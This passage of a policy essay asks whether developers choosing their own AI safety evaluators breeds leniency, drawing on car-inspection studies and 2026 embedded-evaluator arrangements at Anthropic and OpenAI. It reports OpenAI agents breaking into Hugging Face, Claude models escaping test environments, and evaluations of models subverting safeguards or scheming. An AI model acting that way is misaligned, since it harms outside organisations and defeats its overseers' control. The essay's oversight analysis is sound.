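Some drivers would have good reasons to use a station other than their assigned one, such as a new job. One solution is to give each driver a tradable right to visit the assigned station. A driver assigned to the north station could swap with one assigned to the south station, and each station would still have the same number of customers. If the north station became lenient, drivers might pay one another for its places, but the station would earn nothing extra. In theory this works as well as a monopoly, but Santiago would need a market in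 which 1.8 million vehicle owners could trade places for an inspection that costs about $20, and many would not bother to trade.

The other solution is to let drivers use any station but tax those who leave the one assigned to them. The tax has to be large, because a small one deters as many drivers from leaving a lenient station as from joining it. In the two-station example above, any tax high enough to make cheating less attractive would also stop every driver from switching when both stations were honest, so it would offer no more freedom than a fixed assignment. Barahona and colleagues suggest that a better tax would depend on whether the car had failed its first inspection. It could then fall mainly on drivers looking for an easier test and leave the others free to switch.

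## Who pays and who chooses AI evaluators in 2026

Developers, the companies that build AI models, choose who tests their models, as drivers choose who inspects their cars. In 2026 they also negotiated most of the other terms of the testing, which drivers don't do. AI evaluators are outside organisations that test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, such as skill at hacking or a tendency to deceive the people supervising it. Most are small nonprofits. Some evaluators refuse developers' money, but one of the newest, the consulting firm Accenture, is a business partner of the developer that pays it.

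### From early access to desks inside the company

Before 2026, developers mostly gave evaluators access to a model shortly before its release. OpenAI named the US and UK government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) as outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). They received early versions of OpenAI's o3 model and the final launch candidates. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some GPT-5 testers also got versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering.

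Two sets of incidents in 2026 increased the pressure for closer checks. OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, but spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

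In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment and then criticises it. Under the commitment, the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

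Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

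OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, which is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. These are the main terms that the organisations and the press have reported:

| Evaluator and developer | Payment from the developer | Access | Developer's control over publication |
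|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None, apart from free use of models | Employee-like, for six people | Can require narrow redactions, no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Must approve publication |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Yes | More limited than METR's | Greater than over METR |
| METR at OpenAI | None, apart from free use of models | One large training run | Unclear |
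| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, data and staff, for four months | Can request redactions and withhold confirmation of what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Monitoring of training runs | Unclear |

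OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but argues that they do not meet the commitment. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

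### Donations, fees and other business

In its 2025 account of its testing programme, OpenAI says that it offers compensation to every outside assessor and that some decline. It can pay in cash or by subsidising use of its models, and it promises that payment never depends on the results. That rules out paying more for a favourable result, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time. It does not say which assessors accepted compensation. For example, OpenAI reviewed Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 before Irregular published it, but does not say in the account whether Irregular received a fee. Contract excerpts released with the account make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor may need permission to disclose what it earned.

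METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its risk assessments. Donors fund it, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. It won't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also receives money from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But METR acknowledges that developers give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for. A developer could make METR's research more expensive by withdrawing them. With its new funding, METR could presumably buy some of these tokens, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

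Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest that don't involve money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. The ties don't show that METR has softened any finding, but an audit profession would not normally let auditors decide for themselves whether such ties matter.

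Accenture's position is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators, which say they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, so the arrangement could meet the criteria as written. But a harsh report could damage a partnership worth more than the evaluation fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, and on the published facts Accenture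 would not meet that standard.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI resembles consulting more than inspection. It will use its own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help fix them, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but the public learns little about a model's safety from advice meant for its developer.

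Apollo Research also has more than one role. Its website promotes a product called Watcher alongside its research, and it has published joint work with OpenAI on training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the new pilot as a continuation of that work. The experience should help Apollo find problems, but it also means Apollo may have to judge methods it has studied as OpenAI's research partner.

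Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so a developer can't punish a critical report by cutting the institute's income, though the developer can still be slower to share its next model.

### Who chooses the people and the questions

Anthropic and OpenAI both select their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee before the pilot begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These are legitimate concerns when outsiders will handle unreleased models, but the same power would let a developer exclude its toughest critics. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

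Evaluators also need to find relevant information that they don't know to request. METR will examine misaligned behaviour, meaning actions OpenAI did not intend, in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and will see versions of the model saved during training and records of suspicious behaviour. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. METR had argued that investigators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

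Evaluators also have limited access to employees. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considered interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no industry standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

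Employees may hesitate to speak even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell which account is right, but one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

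Transluce has negotiated a partial remedy for restricted access. It can request more access as the work proceeds, and can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can still refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

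### Who can block publication

OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts gave it broad control over what assessors published. One required the assessor to submit any publication for review and obtain written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, which covered most of what a tester would learn before a launch. The quoted wording required approval even for accurate publications that revealed no secrets, although OpenAI said its reviews were meant to protect secrets and check facts.

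The terms improved in 2026 for at least some evaluators. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, but a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic now plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the top tier, which combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to the middle tier's. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

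SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report about chemical and biological weapons. Secrecy is easiest to justify in this area because the details could help an attacker. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI should make redactions less open to abuse. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, and no record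 of this was available, OpenAI could keep the allegation out of the report. Readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Transluce faces a stricter limit on unreleased models. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about it. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's internal agents, so this restriction covers a kind of system that has already caused harm. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see them.

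Developers may also ask for time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a period, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). Security researchers commonly allow this delay so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before the company has repaired it. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a company broke a promise, because publication gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

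### What an evaluation delivers

An emissions test compares a reading with a legal limit. AI evaluations more often end in a measurement or an argued judgement. METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure helps to track progress, but there is no agreed horizon above which a model fails.

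Other evaluations examine the developer's reasoning. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke models to subvert them, that models have not tried to do so during internal use, and that their written reasoning would reveal any attempt. A single pass or fail would hide the fact that evidence can be strong for one claim and weak for another, and that some questions may remain unanswered.

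METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, is a good example of the result. METR had studied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact unpublished information from the review, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. This disagreement is some evidence that METR can publicly criticise the company that granted it access. The review did not require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain anything.

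Outside reviewers can also change how a developer tests its models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, it retrained a version to be as dangerous as possible to see whether an attacker could raise the model's biological or hacking abilities to "High", a level in its safety framework that calls for stronger precautions. Few outsiders have the equipment and skills to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods instead. It changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

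Developers use results from outside evaluators when deciding whether to release a model, but no published agreement lets an evaluator stop a release. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. That fairly describes a voluntary arrangement, although Anthropic would lose public trust if it expelled METR after a critical report.

### Rules that create demand for evaluators

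Governments have also begun to create demand for outside evaluation. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to do so. The accord is voluntary, and each company finds its own partner. According to CNBC, it was still undecided in October who should fund evaluators and to whom they should report. OpenAI has already cited its four pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported, although the pilots' terms differ greatly.

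The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more specific. Developers of the most capable models can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to appoint qualified outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to or safer than one they have already shown to be safe, or they have searched in good time and found nobody suitable. A qualified evaluator needs relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer both appoints the evaluator and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, subject to supervision by the European AI Office. The developer must therefore weigh an unfavourable evaluation, but the evaluation does not by itself make the model illegal.

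American states are moving from voluntary evaluation towards compulsory audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which will give private auditors steady work that does not depend on a chief executive's willingness to be audited. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which also concern outside checks on AI. A 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, much as California licenses smog stations. AB 1405 began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors, through which people could also report misconduct. Legislators can amend a bill heavily before it becomes law, so these drafts show where the two laws came from but may not match what developers must now do.

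## Whether the inspection record carries over to AI evaluators

AI evaluators will not necessarily become lenient just because developers choose them. The argument from car inspections has six premises:

1. The tested party chooses the tester and pays for the test.
2. It values a good result more than a correct one.
3. A bad result is costly.
4. It returns after a good result and leaves after a bad one.
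5. A more lenient tester is available.
6. Leniency is hard to detect.

If all six hold, competing testers should drift towards leniency, because strict ones lose customers and lenient ones rarely get caught.

The vehicle studies support this partly through exceptions. Where manufacturers paid for warranty repairs, a failure cost the driver little, and Californian dealers were about as strict as the state's own inspectors. New York's fleet stations had no outside customers to lose and passed similar vehicles less often than public stations did. But removing one condition doesn't guarantee honesty, since a technician in Mexico City could sell a pass for cash even to a driver he never expected to see again.

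### Choosing and paying

AI developers have more control over their tests than drivers do, because they negotiate the terms as well as choose the tester. They can also discourage evaluators they did not pick. Researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

The comparison is weaker on payment, because METR and Transluce take no fee for their assessments. But a nonprofit evaluator may care most about access to the next model, just as a garage cared more about repeat business than about the inspection fee. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that this may put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that could lose them access. The paper's co-authors include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

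Accepting free computing from a developer also makes an evaluator dependent on it, though to a lesser degree. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators also relied on an OpenAI model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

### Does the developer want the right answer?

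A developer may gain a lot from learning that its model deceives people or breaks out of test environments, because the company uses the model itself and has to answer for what the model does, whereas a driver gains almost nothing from learning that his exhaust is dirty. OpenAI changed its procedure for testing gpt-oss after outside reviewers criticised the procedure, which would have been wasted effort if the company had wanted only a favourable report.

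This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with cars, but the evidence from Chile weakens it. When a competitor arrived, pass rates rose about as much for safety checks as for emissions checks, even though faulty brakes endanger the driver. Some of the extra passes may have been correct, but drivers' interest in their own safety does not seem to have made stations compete by being strict.

A developer can also keep what it learns from an evaluation separate from what the public learns, which a driver whose car fails inspection can't easily do. It might want its engineers to get a frank private briefing while the published report stays mild. If so, evaluators are more likely to be lenient in the report than in the briefing. The developer could then fix many faults, but customers and legislators would still be misled about the ones that remained.

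### What a bad result costs

A critical evaluation may embarrass a developer or persuade it to delay a product, but evaluators still can't block a release.

The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed evaluator every six months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). California's SB 813 creates a state designation for evaluators but does not require developers to hire a designated evaluator. A 2025 version of the bill would have protected developers from some injury and property claims over certified models, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

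Such rules would make evaluations harder to ignore, but they would also give developers more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. If a certificate could protect a company from a billion-dollar lawsuit, the company would want it much more than a driver wants to avoid buying a new catalytic converter.

### Leaving for someone more lenient

Hubbard tracked more than a thousand Fresno drivers and found that those who had failed were less likely to return. There are too few leading AI developers to make a similar estimate, and individual cases are hard to interpret. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). This shows that a developer can turn an evaluator away, but not that Anthropic was punishing the institute for an earlier result. OpenAI, by contrast,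 chose METR as an embedded assessor after METR had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Both decisions came during intense public attention, and developers might choose differently when there is less of it.

Developers can't switch evaluators as easily as drivers switch garages. They have to vet the new evaluator, negotiate a contract and set up secure access, and they have few alternatives. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. A developer that dropped METR would struggle to replace its expertise, which gives METR bargaining power that garages in Fresno lacked.

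But a developer can punish an evaluator without dropping it, by offering less time, fewer interviews or later access to the next model. Where evaluation is voluntary, the developer can also avoid scrutiny entirely by forgoing evaluation.

The supply of evaluators could also grow quickly. The four largest accounting firms already saw a business opportunity in AI audits, according to Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024). In the same article, Senator John Hickenlooper warned of a "race-to-the-bottom scenario" in which companies hire the cheapest auditors. Existing evaluators might become more lenient even before new competitors have any clients. In Chile, existing inspection stations began passing more cars about six months before a competitor opened.

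### How anyone would know

Researchers could detect leniency among car inspectors because they had millions of records from a standard test with a legal limit and, in California, random roadside checks by officials. AI evaluation has no standard test and no equivalent of the roadside checks. Each model is new, and its developer decides who may examine it closely.

The small number of models by itself makes leniency hard to detect. Suppose honest evaluators find a serious problem in half the models they test, and one evaluator finds a problem in only one of six. An honest evaluator would find one or none about 11 percent of the time, so this record is weak evidence of leniency. By contrast, if a garage tested 60 cars that should each have an even chance of failing and failed only ten, the chance of an honest garage failing so few would be less than one in ten million.

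Repeating an AI evaluation would do less to catch leniency than repeating a car test. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that an AI model can respond differently to the same input because of its settings or chance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make sure results revealed much beyond the specific settings tested. Honest evaluators could therefore disagree with each other, so a lenient evaluator could blame its different results on method.

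Expert readers offer some protection against lenient AI evaluations. A smog certificate records a pass, while an evaluator such as METR publishes its reasoning for other researchers to criticise. Those researchers can spot a weak argument, but they can't see what a test would have shown if the evaluator never ran it. Brundage and colleagues report that confidential contracts govern most evaluations and that public reports often omit critical details of the methods.

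Accidents can reveal what an AI evaluation missed, as roadside checks did for emissions inspections. But they do so only after harm has occurred, and they are a biased sample of what evaluations miss, because a model with a dangerous ability may cause no accident until someone misuses it.

### A hypothetical evaluator with five clients

A hypothetical evaluator has five developers as clients, each paying $2 million a year. Its annual costs are $9 million, mostly salaries for specialists it could not easily replace, which leaves a surplus of $1 million. If one client leaves, the evaluator's revenue falls by a fifth, to $8 million, and it loses $1 million a year until it finds another client or dismisses staff. A garage with 1,000 customers would lose only a thousandth of its business if one left.

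Now suppose the evaluator finds something serious. If it publishes a critical report, the client has a 30 percent chance of leaving. If it publishes a mild one, the client stays, but all five clients will leave if anyone exposes the report as lenient. Let *q* be the chance of exposure. Measured in clients, the expected losses are

critical report: 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

mild report: *q* × 5

The mild report costs the evaluator less if *q* is below 6 percent. With 50 clients and the same assumptions, *q* would have to be below 0.6 percent. An evaluator with few clients has less other business to lose if someone exposes it, so a smaller risk of losing one client can tempt it to write a mild report.

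The calculation probably overstates the penalty for exposure, because developers that want mild reports might stay with an evaluator known for writing them. If exposure drove away only two clients, a mild report would lose the evaluator fewer clients on average whenever *q* was below 15 percent. But a 30 percent chance of losing the client may be too high. If it were 16 percent, about the difference between Fresno drivers who had passed and those who had failed, the threshold with five clients would fall to about 3 percent.

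An evaluator that takes no fees would not face the same loss of income as a garage that fails a car. Its donors might even give more after a public dispute, which a garage could not expect. But the evaluator could lose access to a developer's models. If it works with only five developers, losing one could end its research on a fifth of the models it studies.

### Leniency without fraud

An AI evaluator could be lenient without recording anything false, so it would not need a donor car. For example, it could try less hard to draw out a capability. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. An evaluator that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. An attacker who can keep trying has odds closer to the second figure. Both results are accurate,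 but reporting only the first makes the model look much safer than it is.

An evaluator could also choose a narrower scope. It might test the version for public release but not the more capable one that employees use, or examine the model but not the company's system for monitoring it. If the developer set those limits, the evaluator would be lenient by accepting them and still reaching a broad conclusion.

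Evaluators have even more room for leniency in how they word their findings. A report can reassure readers by saying "We found no evidence of sabotage" even if the evaluator had little chance of finding any. A stricter report would say how likely the tests were to detect sabotage if it had occurred.

Honest evaluators can do all these things because they lack time or money, just as a badly trained Californian mechanic could overlook a missing part without meaning to help anyone. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded very short turnaround times. To judge an evaluation, readers therefore need to know the conditions it was done under as well as its results. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist covering whether evaluators had enough time, who selected them and whether the developer had paid them before. This information can't prove leniency, but it would show where leniency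 was most likely.

There is not yet direct evidence that AI evaluators are lenient, as there is for car inspectors. Brundage and colleagues describe softened findings as a risk but do not document a case. Kalkar and colleagues argue by analogy with credit-rating agencies, which judged the safety of investments. A direct test would be to give outside evaluators the same model and the same access, and see whether those who depended on the developer reported fewer problems.

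### The case for competition

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. The government would set the outcomes that regulators had to achieve, and companies could choose and switch between regulators based on cost and efficiency. In theory, regulators could not compete by being lax, because those that missed the government's targets would lose their licences.

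They want competition mainly because it would draw money and talent into better ways of testing and controlling AI. Car inspection offers no evidence against this, because the state set the test and stations had no chance to invent a better one. AI evaluation methods are far less settled. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people had not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A single protected evaluator might keep using a poor method for years, which is a serious objection to copying the monopolies that Barahona and colleagues recommend for Chile.

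The vehicle record is more relevant to the claim that licensing will prevent a race towards leniency. Smog stations had licences too, and the law barred them from competing on strictness, but many did. California eventually began to judge stations by how the cars they had inspected did at later inspections, which required millions of tests. Some of Hadfield and Clark's examples allow similar measurement, such as judging a regulator of self-driving cars by the number of crashes, which a government could count.

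For the most capable models, the outcomes may be too rare to count. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a regulator that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. There will hopefully never be enough attacks to calculate a rate, so they would instead ask a panel of experts whether the regulator's work justified "high confidence" that the model was safe. The panel would have to judge the regulator mainly by its methods, but a regulator can have a sound written procedure and apply it with little effort.

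Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help companies cheat on the government's goals. As warnings, they cite the rating agencies before 2008, which had no formal oversight, and the US aviation regulator before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, whose oversight they call "grossly underfunded". But they argue that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, and that regulators would have reason to expose competitors who cheated.

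Neither advantage is certain for frontier AI. With so few leading developers, a government that licensed ten regulators might have more regulators to watch than companies. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory study of their proposal, notes that the balance between regulators and companies depends on whether the rules cover many AI companies or only those building general-purpose systems. Competitors may not expose each other's cheating either. Most of Mexico City's stations appear to have been cheating at the same time, and a competitor who is also lenient has little to gain from inviting an investigation.

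Businesses that use AI told Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes competing private verifiers, that they want independent assurance but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. If buyers can't recognise a good evaluation, evaluators will compete on price and convenience. Fathom has an interest in the outcome. According to the California Senate's analysis, it sponsored the 2025 bill and hoped to become a certifier under it.

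The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all support outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but they may not all want competing evaluators. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body, funded by the developers, that would test models they volunteered up to 30 days before release. A single body would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, but according to an article in Tech Policy Press, it would put measurement inside the institutions being measured.

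### Public testers, independent appointment and insurers

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. They draw on the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating for a security from one agency could take it to another. Credit rating is in some ways a closer parallel to AI evaluation than car inspection is, because rating agencies also sold expert opinions about complicated products to large, returning clients. Their example also shows that a long record and a well-known name may not be enough to keep an evaluator strict.

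A similar failure occurred in financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also note that many people qualified to evaluate AI have worked for developers, and that some still hold shares they can't yet sell, a problem garages did not have. An evaluator could refuse every fee and still employ people who would lose money if a developer's value fell.

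A publicly funded evaluator doesn't need fees from developers, but it still depends on them for access to their models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to another Tech Policy Press article, and Britain's institute could not make Anthropic submit its model. To remove that dependence, a legislature would have to give the public body a legal right to examine models.

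Insurance would change the evaluator's incentives in another way. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that developers carry compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money. An early example of this idea is the association to which Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. Businessmen founded it after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, and it both inspected and insured boilers, so a lenient inspection could cost it money.

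Insurers may not be able to do this for AI yet. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use, or whether the safety controls those customers claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop a way to verify such claims. A catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer can pay, which would leave insurers with too little reason to worry about the largest losses.

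Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they do not recommend a specific payment model because evidence about how well the alternatives work is limited. The vehicle studies don't remove that uncertainty, because they provide much stronger evidence about what goes wrong when customers choose the inspector than about what happens when someone else does.

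### Assigning evaluators

Barahona and colleagues suggested assigning drivers to stations, and Kalkar and colleagues describe how this might work for AI. A law would require developers to pay into a common fund. An administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would invite bids, reject bidders that lacked the necessary skills or security, and choose among the rest by price or rotation. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick the replacement.

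Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Paying them for each fault could encourage them to exaggerate, as a garage might do to sell repairs.

Assigning evaluators to AI developers should be easier than assigning inspectors to drivers, because a fund for frontier AI would have only a few developers to match, while a city has many drivers with different homes and working hours. Developers would bear the fees, some delay and the risk of showing their secrets to people they had not chosen. The scheme would also need more qualified evaluators than exist now, because if only two organisations can test a model's biological capabilities, rotation means alternating between them.

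### One evaluator for each domain

A government could instead appoint a single evaluator for each kind of risk, such as biological weapons or hacking. Evaluators have already begun to specialise, SecureBio in biological risks and Apollo Research in deception. The government would have to fix the price of the evaluation and make it compulsory, because even a monopolist has to please clients who can refuse to be tested.

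The main drawback would be the loss of alternative methods and second opinions. If the only evaluator of hacking skills overlooked a technique, nobody else would be responsible for noticing. A government might also hesitate to dismiss an organisation that employed most of the country's experts. The government could limit these risks by putting the work out to tender every few years and paying other groups to check samples of it, although the checks would require some of the same scarce experts.

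### Making it harder to switch

Developers could commit to an evaluator for a fixed term, say three years, and give it the right to publish a statement if they ended the contract early. This would weaken a developer's threat to switch evaluators after one critical report. The threat would return as the contract neared renewal, so an evaluator might become more cautious about criticizing the developer in its final year. A single non-renewable term would avoid this, but the evaluator would have to leave just as it had come to know the company well.

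Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, have stronger protection. Kalkar and colleagues report that the separate trustees of the trust that finances the board must consent before anyone ends a member's contract. An AI developer could give similar trustees a veto over dismissing its evaluator.

Hadfield and Clark want the opposite, since their system relies on companies being able to switch fairly easily. Both concerns are reasonable. A developer tied to an incompetent evaluator would waste money and learn little. Barahona and colleagues suggest taxing drivers who switch after failing. A similar compromise would let developers change evaluators freely after a favourable report but require an outside body's approval after a critical one. That body would need to decide what counts as critical, which is harder for a long report than for a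 smog test.

### Separating evaluation from other business

A rule could bar evaluators from selling consulting, software or other services to the developers they assess. It would exclude arrangements such as Accenture's with Anthropic and would force organisations such as Goodfire to choose between helping a developer and assessing it. To cover individuals, the rule would also need to limit shareholdings and require evaluators to wait before taking jobs at companies they had assessed.

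Small evaluators would lose income and some of the knowledge they gain by working alongside developers. The benefit would be real but limited. Barring stations from doing repairs did not prevent leniency in Mexico City and probably did not prevent it in Sweden.

### Blind retests

The closest equivalent of an undercover car is a model in which officials have planted a fault. A public body could train a model to conceal a dangerous skill, mix it in with ordinary assignments and see whether the evaluator found the skill. This would work better with outside evaluators than with embedded ones, who know which company and model they are examining. To be realistic, the test model would have to be about as capable as the newest models, so officials would probably need a developer's help to build it. Officials should also send some sound models, or they would reward evaluators for raising false alarms.

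A simpler check is for a second evaluator to repeat part of the work without knowing the first one's conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for replication, which neither the companies that paid into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto. METR's investigation used $400,000 of computing, so repeating all of it would cost about that much again, before salaries. Repeating a tenth of the tests, chosen at random afterwards, would be much cheaper and could still deter the original evaluator from being lenient.

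### Comparing evaluators' results

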